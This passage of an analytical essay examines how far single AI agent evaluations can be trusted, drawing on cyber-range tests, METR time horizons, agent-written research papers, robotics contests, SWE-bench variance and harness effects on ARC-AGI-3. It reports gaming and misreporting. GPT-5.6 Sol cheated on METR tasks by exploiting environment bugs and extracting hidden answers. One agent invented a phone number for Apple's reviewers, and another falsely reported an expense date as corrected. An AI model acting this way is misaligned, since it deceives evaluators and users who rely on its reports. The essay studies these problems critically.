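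Comparisons with other models were weaker. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI's later post lists 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, without explaining the change. A gap of one run in ten can't show which model is better, so the correction should hardly affect how anyone compares them.

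Even being the first model to finish is weaker evidence of superiority than it sounds. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, finished none of its ten runs. If the two models had the same success rate, a gap of at least three successes would occur about 21% of the time. The average number of completed steps is more informative because it includes partial progress from every run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

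Cooling Tower also shows why failures need interpretation. It simulates a site with operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. The earlier version of Mythos Preview did not complete it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the sections that simulate ordinary IT systems. The newer version succeeded three times only a month later.

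A harder test in December 2026 gave much more decisive results. The test, Zero Energy, simulates a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. A model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its remaining run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

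A small number of runs is enough to compare these two agents. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only two attempts, chance would produce such a complete split between it and GPT-6.2 Astra only about 1% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues are right that a handful of runs usually can't rank agents, but it can when one agent always succeeds and the other never does. Reliability is less certain, because twelve successes in a row are compatible with a success rate as low as 74%.

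Mathur reports that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. The error affected every run, so more runs of the same kind would not have corrected it. AISI still called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post, because the models had behaved in new ways that suggested further ability. The models' success from an easier starting point does not establish that they would succeed from the intended one, although AISI may be right about their ability in general. AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

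Repeating the same simulation can't show whether the ability extends to real networks. In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. The Last Ones had no defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. Zero Energy had stronger controls and so provided some evidence, but it still had no human defence team, and the testers had switched off the models' own safeguards.

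In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. So the absence of defenders made the test easier than some real attacks, while the network's security controls may have made it harder than others.

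### Was the success real?

Evaluators may also be wrong about which runs succeeded, because an agent can satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, encountered this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep working. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR used more than a hundred programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

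GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of these tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

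| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR trusts |

Counting cheating as failure suits a user who wants to know how often the model does a task as asked. But it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the scoring program, which few people want to know for its own sake.

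Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper limit of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

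Across many tasks, cheating made METR's estimate uncertain, but in a one-off evaluation, a single exploit can turn a failure into an apparent success. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so an honest result may depend partly on how clearly the evaluator stated the rules.

A success can also be real but less complete than it sounds. In the iPhone app experiment, Kapoor and colleagues defined success as the agent publishing an app in Apple's App Store. The agent did so, but the app had a sound switch that didn't work, and the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the right one. The team noticed the false number only later. The experiment still proved that an agent could get an app through Apple's review almost unaided, but publication was not evidence that the agent had given Apple truthful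 information.

### Two rejected research papers

No program can tell whether a research paper is good, so people have to judge it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main research question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Because the papers were not public, the agent could not find the answers online or have learned them in training. The people who had written each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper on the same question as they would review a submission to a leading conference.

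One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold and had six days and a budget of thousands of dollars. The original authors helped set the budgets but gave no hints about promising approaches.

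The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. The reviewers criticised the data, experiments and writing, and found no new contribution, although minor findings in each paper interested them. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and taken those failures as proof that no usable signal existed.

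The agents that wrote the rejected papers still managed to review the literature, repair faulty computing environments, run hundreds of experiments and produce finished documents. Before the results were known, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about failures had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The two runs show that agents can do this engineering, though neither run produced good research.

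The number of rejections alone is weak evidence, since there were only two. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper had that chance, both would fail 49% of the time. If each had a 5% chance, as a pessimist might have estimated, both would fail about 90% of the time. Two rejections are therefore less than twice as likely under the pessimist's estimate as under the collaborators'.

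The logs are more informative than the verdicts. Both agents began with ideas that the reviewers found reasonable, then dropped them after small or poorly designed tests. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of trying a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues also checked several incidental explanations. They repaired a software fault and extended the deadline by a day, but both agents still finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. The team then repeated the tables task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

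These checks make it less likely that a broken tool or a shortage of money explains the failures, but they don't rule out poor elicitation. Earlier trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off had produced much worse papers, so the settings mattered. The team spent less time adapting Codex than OpenClaw, and could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in AI research. Two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators thought a weak scaffold might explain a failed run.

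The judges were unusually well qualified but not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and several were co-authors of the study. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A borderline verdict on an agent's paper would therefore mean little, though scores of 1 and 2 were not borderline. It would help to have the same reviewers grade papers that people had written in six days, without telling them who wrote each one.

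The two cases also can't represent AI research in general. The team chose questions that it thought were typical of good experimental papers, and other kinds of research may require less creativity. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay for a wider audience, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon automate its own development. They call the findings tentative and plan to test more papers and newer models. Their title is much less cautious, since it makes a general claim about agents based on the failure of a few agents on two questions.

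The study is better evidence about whether success on one task extends to another. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a similar setup, with the older Claude Opus 4.6, had published the iPhone app. Both projects required an agent to work for days, use many tools and recover from errors. Someone who had seen only the app might have expected the same kind of agent to manage a research project, but the research also required recognising a weak idea and starting again.

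## How much would the result change if the agent ran again?

At the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, each team ran the course on two successive days, and a different team would have won if only the first day had counted.

### Two days at the DARPA finals

DARPA gave a robot one point for each task it completed, out of eight, and broke ties by elapsed time. Only a team's better run counted. CHIMP, a four-limbed robot from Carnegie Mellon University that could roll on tracks, led after the first day. Live Science's *Apelike Robot Dominates First Day of DARPA Robotics Competition* gives the unofficial top five for that day, and Carnegie Mellon University (2015) gives the times that decided the final top three places.

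| Team | First day | Second day | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | At most 7 tasks | 8 tasks in 44:28 | 1 |
| IHMC (Florida) | 7 tasks in 56:04 | 8 tasks in 50:26 | 2 |
| Tartan Rescue (CHIMP) | 8 tasks in 55:15 | Several tasks unfinished | 3 |
| NimbRo (Germany) | 7 tasks in 34:00 | At most 7 tasks | 4 |
| RoboSimian (NASA) | 7 tasks in 47:59 | At most 7 tasks | 5 |
| MIT | 7 tasks in 50:25 | At most 7 tasks | 6 |
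| WPI-CMU | 7 tasks in about 59:30 | 7 tasks in just over 56 minutes | 7 |

The "at most 7 tasks" entries follow from the other results. Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session* reports that only CHIMP completed all eight tasks on the first day, and Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) reports that only KAIST, IHMC and CHIMP did so on either day.

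If DARPA had stopped after the first day, CHIMP would have won, and KAIST, the eventual champion, would have finished sixth at best. If only the second day had counted, KAIST and IHMC would still have taken the top two places, but CHIMP would have finished behind WPI-CMU, which completed seven tasks that day.

Even first place depended on time, because three teams had completed all eight tasks. KAIST finished six minutes ahead of IHMC and won a million dollars more. A robot could easily lose six minutes. Atkeson and colleagues, who were on the WPI-CMU team, report that their robot stood in front of the stairs for at least that long on the second day because the data link to its operators had failed. Without that delay, it would have finished in about 50 minutes, close to MIT's time from the first day.

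CHIMP's lead on the first day had been just as fragile. The robot fell in a doorway and lay there for several minutes before it got up by itself. It finished with less than five minutes to spare, and DARPA would have added ten minutes to its time if people had lifted it.

### Why the second day went differently

Conditions differed between the two days. Each run included a surprise task, which was a lever or switch on the first day and a plug on the second. Ackerman and Guizzo's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, an account for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that teams found the plug by far the hardest of the possible surprise tasks. DARPA also deliberately disrupted the data link to imitate a disaster, and JetsonHacks' *DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals 2015 Day 2* (2015), a hobbyist's report, describes the disruption as less severe on the second day. That may have helped some teams,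 but Atkeson and colleagues understood that CHIMP lost its link during several tasks that day when it should have had full communications. These included the driving task, where CHIMP crashed the car.

The robots had changed too. MIT's robot broke its right arm in a fall on the first day, and the team spent the night taking it apart to repair it. Ackerman and Guizzo saw far fewer falls on the second day. The gap between a team's two results therefore reflects differences in the task, the link and the robot's condition, as well as run-to-run variance.

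IHMC's two runs show that small errors can cause large differences in results. Its robot fell twice on the first day. On the rubble, it stepped too far forward and down, and its ankle reached the end of its range. On the stairs, the last task, a software bug made it treat a half-supported foot as fully supported, so it lost its balance and ran out of time. The next day it completed the course without a mistake. A bug like the one on the stairs matters only when a foot lands in the wrong place, so a robot running the same software might fall in one run and climb safely in another.

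WPI-CMU's robot was much more consistent. It never fell or needed a restart, and it performed similarly on both days. Atkeson and colleagues asked why it was steadier than CHIMP, which many people had expected to be almost impossible to knock over. WPI-CMU's operators aimed to complete tasks and ignored the clock, while CHIMP's operators tried to be fast, which may explain the difference. Operators made mistakes under time pressure, which supports part of this explanation, but no robot appeared to fall because it was moving too quickly. The comparison also covers only two runs of each robot.

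WPI-CMU performed consistently across its two runs but placed only seventh, because DARPA counted only each team's better run. If DARPA had added the points from both days, IHMC would have had 15, KAIST at most 15, WPI-CMU 14, and CHIMP at most 14.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

Evaluators of software agents can remove most of these differences between runs by restoring the same files and giving the agent the same instructions each time. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 such runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that people had reported in open-source software. The agent has to change the code, and automated tests check whether the change works.

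The researchers used three models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training in coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. They ran each model in two scaffolds, a minimal one they had written called nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. They also used two temperature settings, which control how random the choice of each token is. They ran each of the twelve resulting configurations on all 500 tasks ten times.

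Published scores on this benchmark often come from a single run through the tasks. In this experiment, each configuration ran ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For instance, DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, but its scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% and ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%.

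The median standard deviation (how far scores typically fall from their average) across the twelve configurations was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two equally good agents that each run the benchmark once will differ by at least two points about 35% of the time and by at least three points about 16% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers claim improvements of about this size after testing each agent once.

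Scores varied between runs even at a temperature of 0, where a model should always produce the token with the highest probability and every run should be identical. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%, and Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym from 19.8% to 25.2%. Computers round numbers during a calculation, and the rounding can depend on how a server divides the work and which other requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model produces.

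Bjarnason and colleagues note that the variation never fell at temperature 0 and sometimes rose. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. But ten scores give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so a rise of that size could easily be due to chance. The effect on average performance was much clearer. DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at 0, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 to make results repeatable may therefore get a worse agent whose results still vary.

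### From five hundred tasks to one

The standard deviation of 1.5 points is for an average over 500 tasks, where good luck on some tasks cancels bad luck on others. A one-off evaluation usually has only one task, so luck can't average out and the result can be much less predictable.

The published figure also gives an estimate of the variation on a single task. If luck on one task has no effect on luck on another, the standard deviation of an average over *n* tasks is smaller than that of a typical single task by a factor of √*n*. For 500 tasks that factor is about 22.4, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points for the average implies about 34 points for a typical single task.

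If a success scores 100 and a failure scores 0, a standard deviation of 34 points corresponds to an agent that solves a task about 87% of the time, or about 13% of the time. For an agent that solves a task with probability *p*, the standard deviation of its score on that task is 100 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and highest, at 50 points, when it succeeds half the time.

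The estimate assumes that the tasks are independent. If a slow server had spoiled many runs on the same day, some of the variation in the benchmark score would have come from that shared cause, and the figure for a single task would be too high. That figure is also an average over tasks that behave very differently.

Repeated attempts show how much tasks differ in difficulty for an agent. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% of the tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and about 0.5% of them all five times (pass^5). Its actual pass@5 was 52.9%, and its pass^5 was 15.5%. So in five attempts, the agent would be expected to solve about 15% of the tasks every time, fail about 47% every time, and have mixed results on the remaining 37%.

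Someone who watched a single run on one of those 37% of tasks might think the agent capable or incapable, and couldn't tell from the run that the task belonged to this group.

These figures come from open-weight models, which are weaker than the frontier models that most one-off evaluations test. A stronger model would solve more of the 500 tasks every time, so its results on this benchmark would vary less. But evaluators would have little reason to run a one-off evaluation on tasks it always solves.

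### How two runs drift apart

A language model computes each token from all the text before it, including its own earlier output. So once two runs differ by a single token, further differences become more likely. The agent may then run a different command, get a different result and plan its next step from that.

Bjarnason and colleagues found the first token where pairs of runs differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was the fifth token at its recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the ninth at the recommended temperature and the 32nd at temperature 0. The first difference always came within the first 1% of a run.

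One pair of runs had opposite outcomes. Qwen3-32B had to change Django, a framework for building websites in Python, so that programmers could loop directly over the pages of a long list. At temperature 0, the two runs were identical for 93 tokens. The model then wrote that it would "search for" the relevant code in one run and "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, the agent correctly guessed which file it needed and searched only there, but it inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second run, it searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and put the change in the right place.

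The example shows how a trivial difference can come before a large one, but early divergence can't fully explain why outcomes change. Devstral-2's runs in nano-agent also diverged early, yet its pass^5 was 49.1%, meaning it solved about half of the tasks in all five runs. Most differences in wording are harmless, and some differences in approach lead to equally good solutions. The outcome changes only if one path leads to a mistake that the agent doesn't correct.

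Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more as tasks get longer, because small differences have more time to grow, but they did not test this. Their scaffolds also kept the whole history of each run, whereas scaffolds for very long tasks often shorten or summarise it, which could introduce further differences.

A longer task also gives an agent more chances to recover. The agents that wrote the C compiler had tests that exposed broken code, and later sessions could repair earlier mistakes. Some of the luck may have averaged out over nearly 2,000 sessions, much as it does over 500 benchmark tasks. But it would have averaged out less if early mistakes often went unnoticed or became too hard to undo, and we can't tell from Carlini's single run how often that happened.

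### Long office tasks

Some evidence on longer tasks comes from *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers installed 23 real business applications, including accounting, customer-management and document software, and gave agents 106 tasks to do through a web browser. Most tasks involved several applications and more than 100 steps. The researchers restored the applications to the same starting state before every run, then checked the result against a series of checkpoints, such as whether an invoice existed and had the right date.

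The agents often did much of a task but almost never completed one. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best partial score, earning 43.9% of the available points, but passed every checkpoint on only four of the 106 tasks (3.8%). GPT-5.5 had nearly the same partial score and completed two tasks. GPT-5.4 had a partial score of only 37.0% but also completed four. With such small counts, another round of runs could easily change the models' order.

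Shi and colleagues explain the low completion rate by calculating that an agent with a 95% chance of passing each checkpoint has only a 54% chance of passing all twelve in a task, if a mistake at one does not affect the others. If the agent noticed and corrected half of its mistakes, its chance of passing would rise to 97.5% for each checkpoint and about 74% for all twelve.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to process an employee's expenses. It entered a bill dated 19 March instead of 20 March, noticed the error and planned to correct it. It then moved on to the payment without checking that the correction had worked, and reported that the bill had the right date. The agent earned 16 of the 20 points for the task but failed it.

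One mistake can also lead to others. In another task, Opus 4.6 had to create a customer record for a company. It also filled in the name of a contact person, and the accounting software created a record for that person instead. The agent attached two invoices and a payment to the wrong customer. The customer record was worth only one of the 33 points, but the agent lost ten points because of the mistake.

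A cascade like this shows how a small difference could decide a run, but it doesn't show that the original mistake was luck. Six of the nine models that Shi and colleagues compared on this task failed to create the company's record. Some never reached that step, but several made the same error as Opus 4.6. The form was probably confusing, in which case a second run would often go wrong in the same way.

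All the models also passed fewer of the late checkpoints than of the early ones. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that agents become less reliable as a task goes on. But later steps often depend on earlier ones, so even an agent that was equally reliable at every step would show some decline.

Repeated attempts are better evidence of run-to-run variance. Shi and colleagues gave four models three attempts at each task and kept the best partial score, which raised the average by about 8 points. (They call this pass@3, although it averages partial scores.) If scores on a task roughly follow a bell curve, the best of three attempts will average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A gain of 8 points therefore suggests a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points on a typical task.

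That is much less than the 34 points for a coding task, partly because the two scores measure different things. A partial score adds up many checkpoints, so some luck cancels out within a single run, whereas one wrong date fails the whole run under pass-or-fail scoring. An evaluator who records how far an agent got will therefore usually get a steadier result than one who watches the same run but records only whether it finished.

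### Does reliability rise with accuracy?

As models improve, their average scores rise, but their results may not become more repeatable at the same pace. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in an agent's results that comes from differences between questions, some of which are harder than others. The rest comes from repetition, because an agent may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. An agent that gets the same result on every attempt at each question has an ICC of 1, while an ICC near 0 means that nearly all the variation comes from repetition.

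The researchers, who work at the search company You.com, used two sets of questions, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty, many of which require several tools. The FRAMES questions require an agent to combine facts from several documents, and the researchers used a random sample of 50. They mainly compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5, both with web search and 64 attempts at each question.

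| Questions | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, GPT-5 | ICC, GPT-4o | ICC, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 22.7% | 62.3% | 0.561 | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 | 23.2% | 54.2% | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 44.2% | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 77.3% | 0.735 | 0.496 |

On GAIA, GPT-5 had both the higher accuracy and the higher ICC, which Mustahsan and colleagues read as a sign that it was more reliable as well as more capable. On FRAMES, it had the higher accuracy but the lower ICC. The researchers suggest that greater ability can itself make results more variable. The time limit may also explain the lower ICC. The researchers stopped any attempt that reached 120 seconds and counted it as wrong, so a slower agent that often finished close to the limit could look erratic.

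The ICC can be a misleading guide to how much a result would change on a second attempt, because it also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. GPT-4o failed almost every question at GAIA's third level, so a second attempt would usually give the same result. Its ICC was still low, because its results barely differed between questions and most of the little variation that remained was between attempts at the same question.

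The variances that Mustahsan and colleagues published make it possible to calculate the repetition part separately, as a standard deviation on a typical question.

| Questions | Standard deviation on repetition, GPT-4o | Standard deviation on repetition, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 28 points | 23 points |
| GAIA level 2 | 25 points | 25 points |
| GAIA level 3 | 21 points | 31 points |
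| FRAMES | 25 points | 30 points |

By this measure, GPT-5 was more consistent than GPT-4o only on the easiest GAIA questions. At the third level, its ICC was twice GPT-4o's, but its results varied more from one attempt to the next. All eight figures lie between 21 and 31 points, not far below the 34 points implied by the coding experiment, even though the tasks and models were different. The similarity is some evidence that the estimate for a single task is about right.

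Whether an agent has become more accurate is a separate question from whether it answers consistently, but Mustahsan and colleagues combine the two when they argue that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the agent's ICC improves too. GPT-5's lead of almost 14 points on FRAMES is based on 3,200 attempts by each model, far too many for luck to explain it. The lead could be real on these questions even if a user would still find GPT-5's individual answers unpredictable.

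As a model improves, it goes from never completing a hard task to sometimes completing it, and perhaps later to always completing it. Results vary most when it sometimes completes the task, which explains the pattern in the second table. Evaluators tend to choose one-off tasks near the limit of what agents can do, where a second run is most likely to give a different result.

Reliability also improves slowly at first, and then quickly, as the average success rate rises. If the chance of completing a task rises from 10% to 50%, the chance of five successes in a row rises from almost zero to 3%. If the chance of completing the task then rises to 90%, the chance of five in a row rises to 59%.

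The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested fit this pattern to some extent. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, about 29 points higher than DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, and its lead grew to about 34 points when all five attempts had to succeed (pass^5). But Devstral-2's consistency also depended on its scaffold and settings. In R2E-Gym at temperature 0, allowing five attempts instead of one raised its score by 24.9 points, the largest gain of any configuration. In nano-agent at its recommended temperature, the gain was only 12.7 points.

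## How much of the result is due to the people who prepared the agent?

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. It includes choosing a scaffold and its settings, which made such a difference to Devstral-2's consistency, as well as writing prompts, setting a budget, making practice runs and helping an agent that gets stuck. A score reflects both this work and the model's ability, and repeating the run doesn't show how much each contributed.

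### The parts of a score

Evaluators can separate a model from its scaffold if they test several models in several scaffolds and run every combination more than once. They can then treat each score as a sum:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, defines the main terms. The average of all the scores is μ. The model effect, α, is a model's average across all scaffolds and runs, minus μ. The scaffold effect, β, is a scaffold's average across all models and runs, minus μ. The interaction, γ, is the average for a model and scaffold pair, minus μ, α and β, so it is positive when a scaffold suits one model unusually well. The noise, ε, is a single run's score minus its pair's average.

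If every pair of model and scaffold has the same number of runs, the total variation in scores divides exactly into shares for the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and noise. *MedicalHarness* adds the scaffold and interaction shares together because both would be zero if each model scored equally well with every scaffold.

The division is impossible if each model runs only in its own team's scaffold. Suppose model A scores 60 in scaffold X and model B scores 40 in scaffold Y. Apart from noise, the gap of 20 points is

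[α(A) − α(B)] + [β(X) − β(Y)] + [γ(A,X) − γ(B,Y)]

and two scores cannot determine three unknown differences. If the teams exchanged scaffolds and both scores stayed the same, the whole gap would be due to the models. If A then fell to 40 and B rose to 60, it would be due to the scaffolds. A hundred more runs of each original pair would reduce the noise without showing which of these is true. Behnke's concession that a competition evaluates a whole system applies here too.

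Published comparisons often test a model in its developer's own scaffold. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 85 professional engineering tasks, such as sizing the electrical cables for a building. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, had the best average over three runs, 50.6%. They also single out other models paired with their developers' scaffolds, such as xAI's Grok 4.7 in Grok Build and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity. These scores may be enough for someone choosing a product, but they don't show how much of Anthropic's lead is due to its model.

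The way evaluators build a test can also favour some agents. Han and colleagues kept redesigning 41 of the 85 tasks until they were no longer easy for Claude Opus 5 in a scaffold called Hermes Agent. Those tasks may therefore be harder for this pair than for other agents of similar ability.

### The operators at the DARPA finals

Every robot at the 2015 DARPA finals depended on a team of people during the run as well as before it. According to Atkeson and colleagues, no robot was fully autonomous or fully remote-controlled. An operator usually marked an object, such as a valve, in the robot's camera images or laser scans. The software then refined the estimate of the object's position, planned the movement and kept the robot balanced. Most teams had written only one plan for each task because they knew what kind of door handle, valve and vehicle to expect.

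The operators had practised for months, but each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a restart, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest expecting the robots to be the main difficulty, but came away believing it was the operators, who were responsible for both the good performance and many of the failures.

An operator may have won a team one task by finding the valve quickly and lost it another by giving a hurried command. The final task count shows only the net result. Separate tests of operators and software would have shown more, though some of what the software did was useful only with a good operator. WPI-CMU's robot stopped moving when it detected it was losing its balance, which gave the operator time to recover. This prevented several falls in practice and at the finals. In the formula above, preventing those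 falls would count as an interaction, because neither the software nor the operator could have done it alone.

The top six teams reported these errors themselves, and there is no matching count for the lower-placed teams. We therefore can't tell whether the top teams' operators made fewer errors or their robots got further despite the errors.

### One model in two harnesses

Comparisons are cleaner with software agents, because evaluators can keep the same model and change only the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games on a coloured grid. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

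ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results from two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations by replacing older material with a condensed version (compaction).

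| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Changing the harness raised Astra's best score by 37.2 points, from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the better result also cost less. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported the previous record, 30.16%, in July. On the Standard harness, Astra beat Opus 5 by 32.5 points, slightly less than it gained from the change of harness. ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 only at high effort, where Astra led by 24.6 points and gained 45.1 from the other harness. The two companies' "high" settings may not be equivalent, but in both comparisons the harness mattered at least as much as the choice between these two models.

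The harness also changed how much reasoning effort seemed to matter. Scores spanned 45 points on the Standard harness but only about three on the Provider Adapter. The smaller range is partly because an agent scoring 96.7% has almost no room to improve, so the test may not show a real benefit of extra reasoning. Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little on the Standard harness. With one published score per setting, this could be a real effect or chance.

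After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9%, scored with the Provider Adapter, with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the older model's score came from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. Of the 92 points between the two scores, 55 remain when both models use the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from moving Astra to the Provider Adapter. The split might be different if GPT-5.6 Sol were moved first, because it might gain more or less from the change than Astra did.

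OpenAI had tried something close to this in July. Bigio and Sanders report in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model gained 25 points, fewer than Astra's 37, but the two tests used different sets of games, so the difference may not be an interaction.

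According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder adds that the dispute depends on whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, identical rules would have handicapped OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the settings it recommends because they are part of a service it sells. Its explanation is still plausible, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra fit it well.

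ARC Prize now uses the two harnesses for different purposes. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built. Neither harness gives the model any information about the games, so Astra's 37 points come from a general choice about memory. *Schema* (2026), a paper about another scaffold for the same benchmark, argues that frontier models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right scaffold to use their knowledge.

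ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. Astra built a small library of tools for some games, including a route finder for a maze with moving guards. ARC Prize advises readers to treat those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

A table of scores can easily omit these distinctions. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to November 2026, lists a single ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.95% for the GPT-6 family, far above anything Astra achieved on the Standard harness. In the same column, it lists 10.05% for Grok 4.7 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. The differences between these scores may therefore reflect the harnesses as well as the models.

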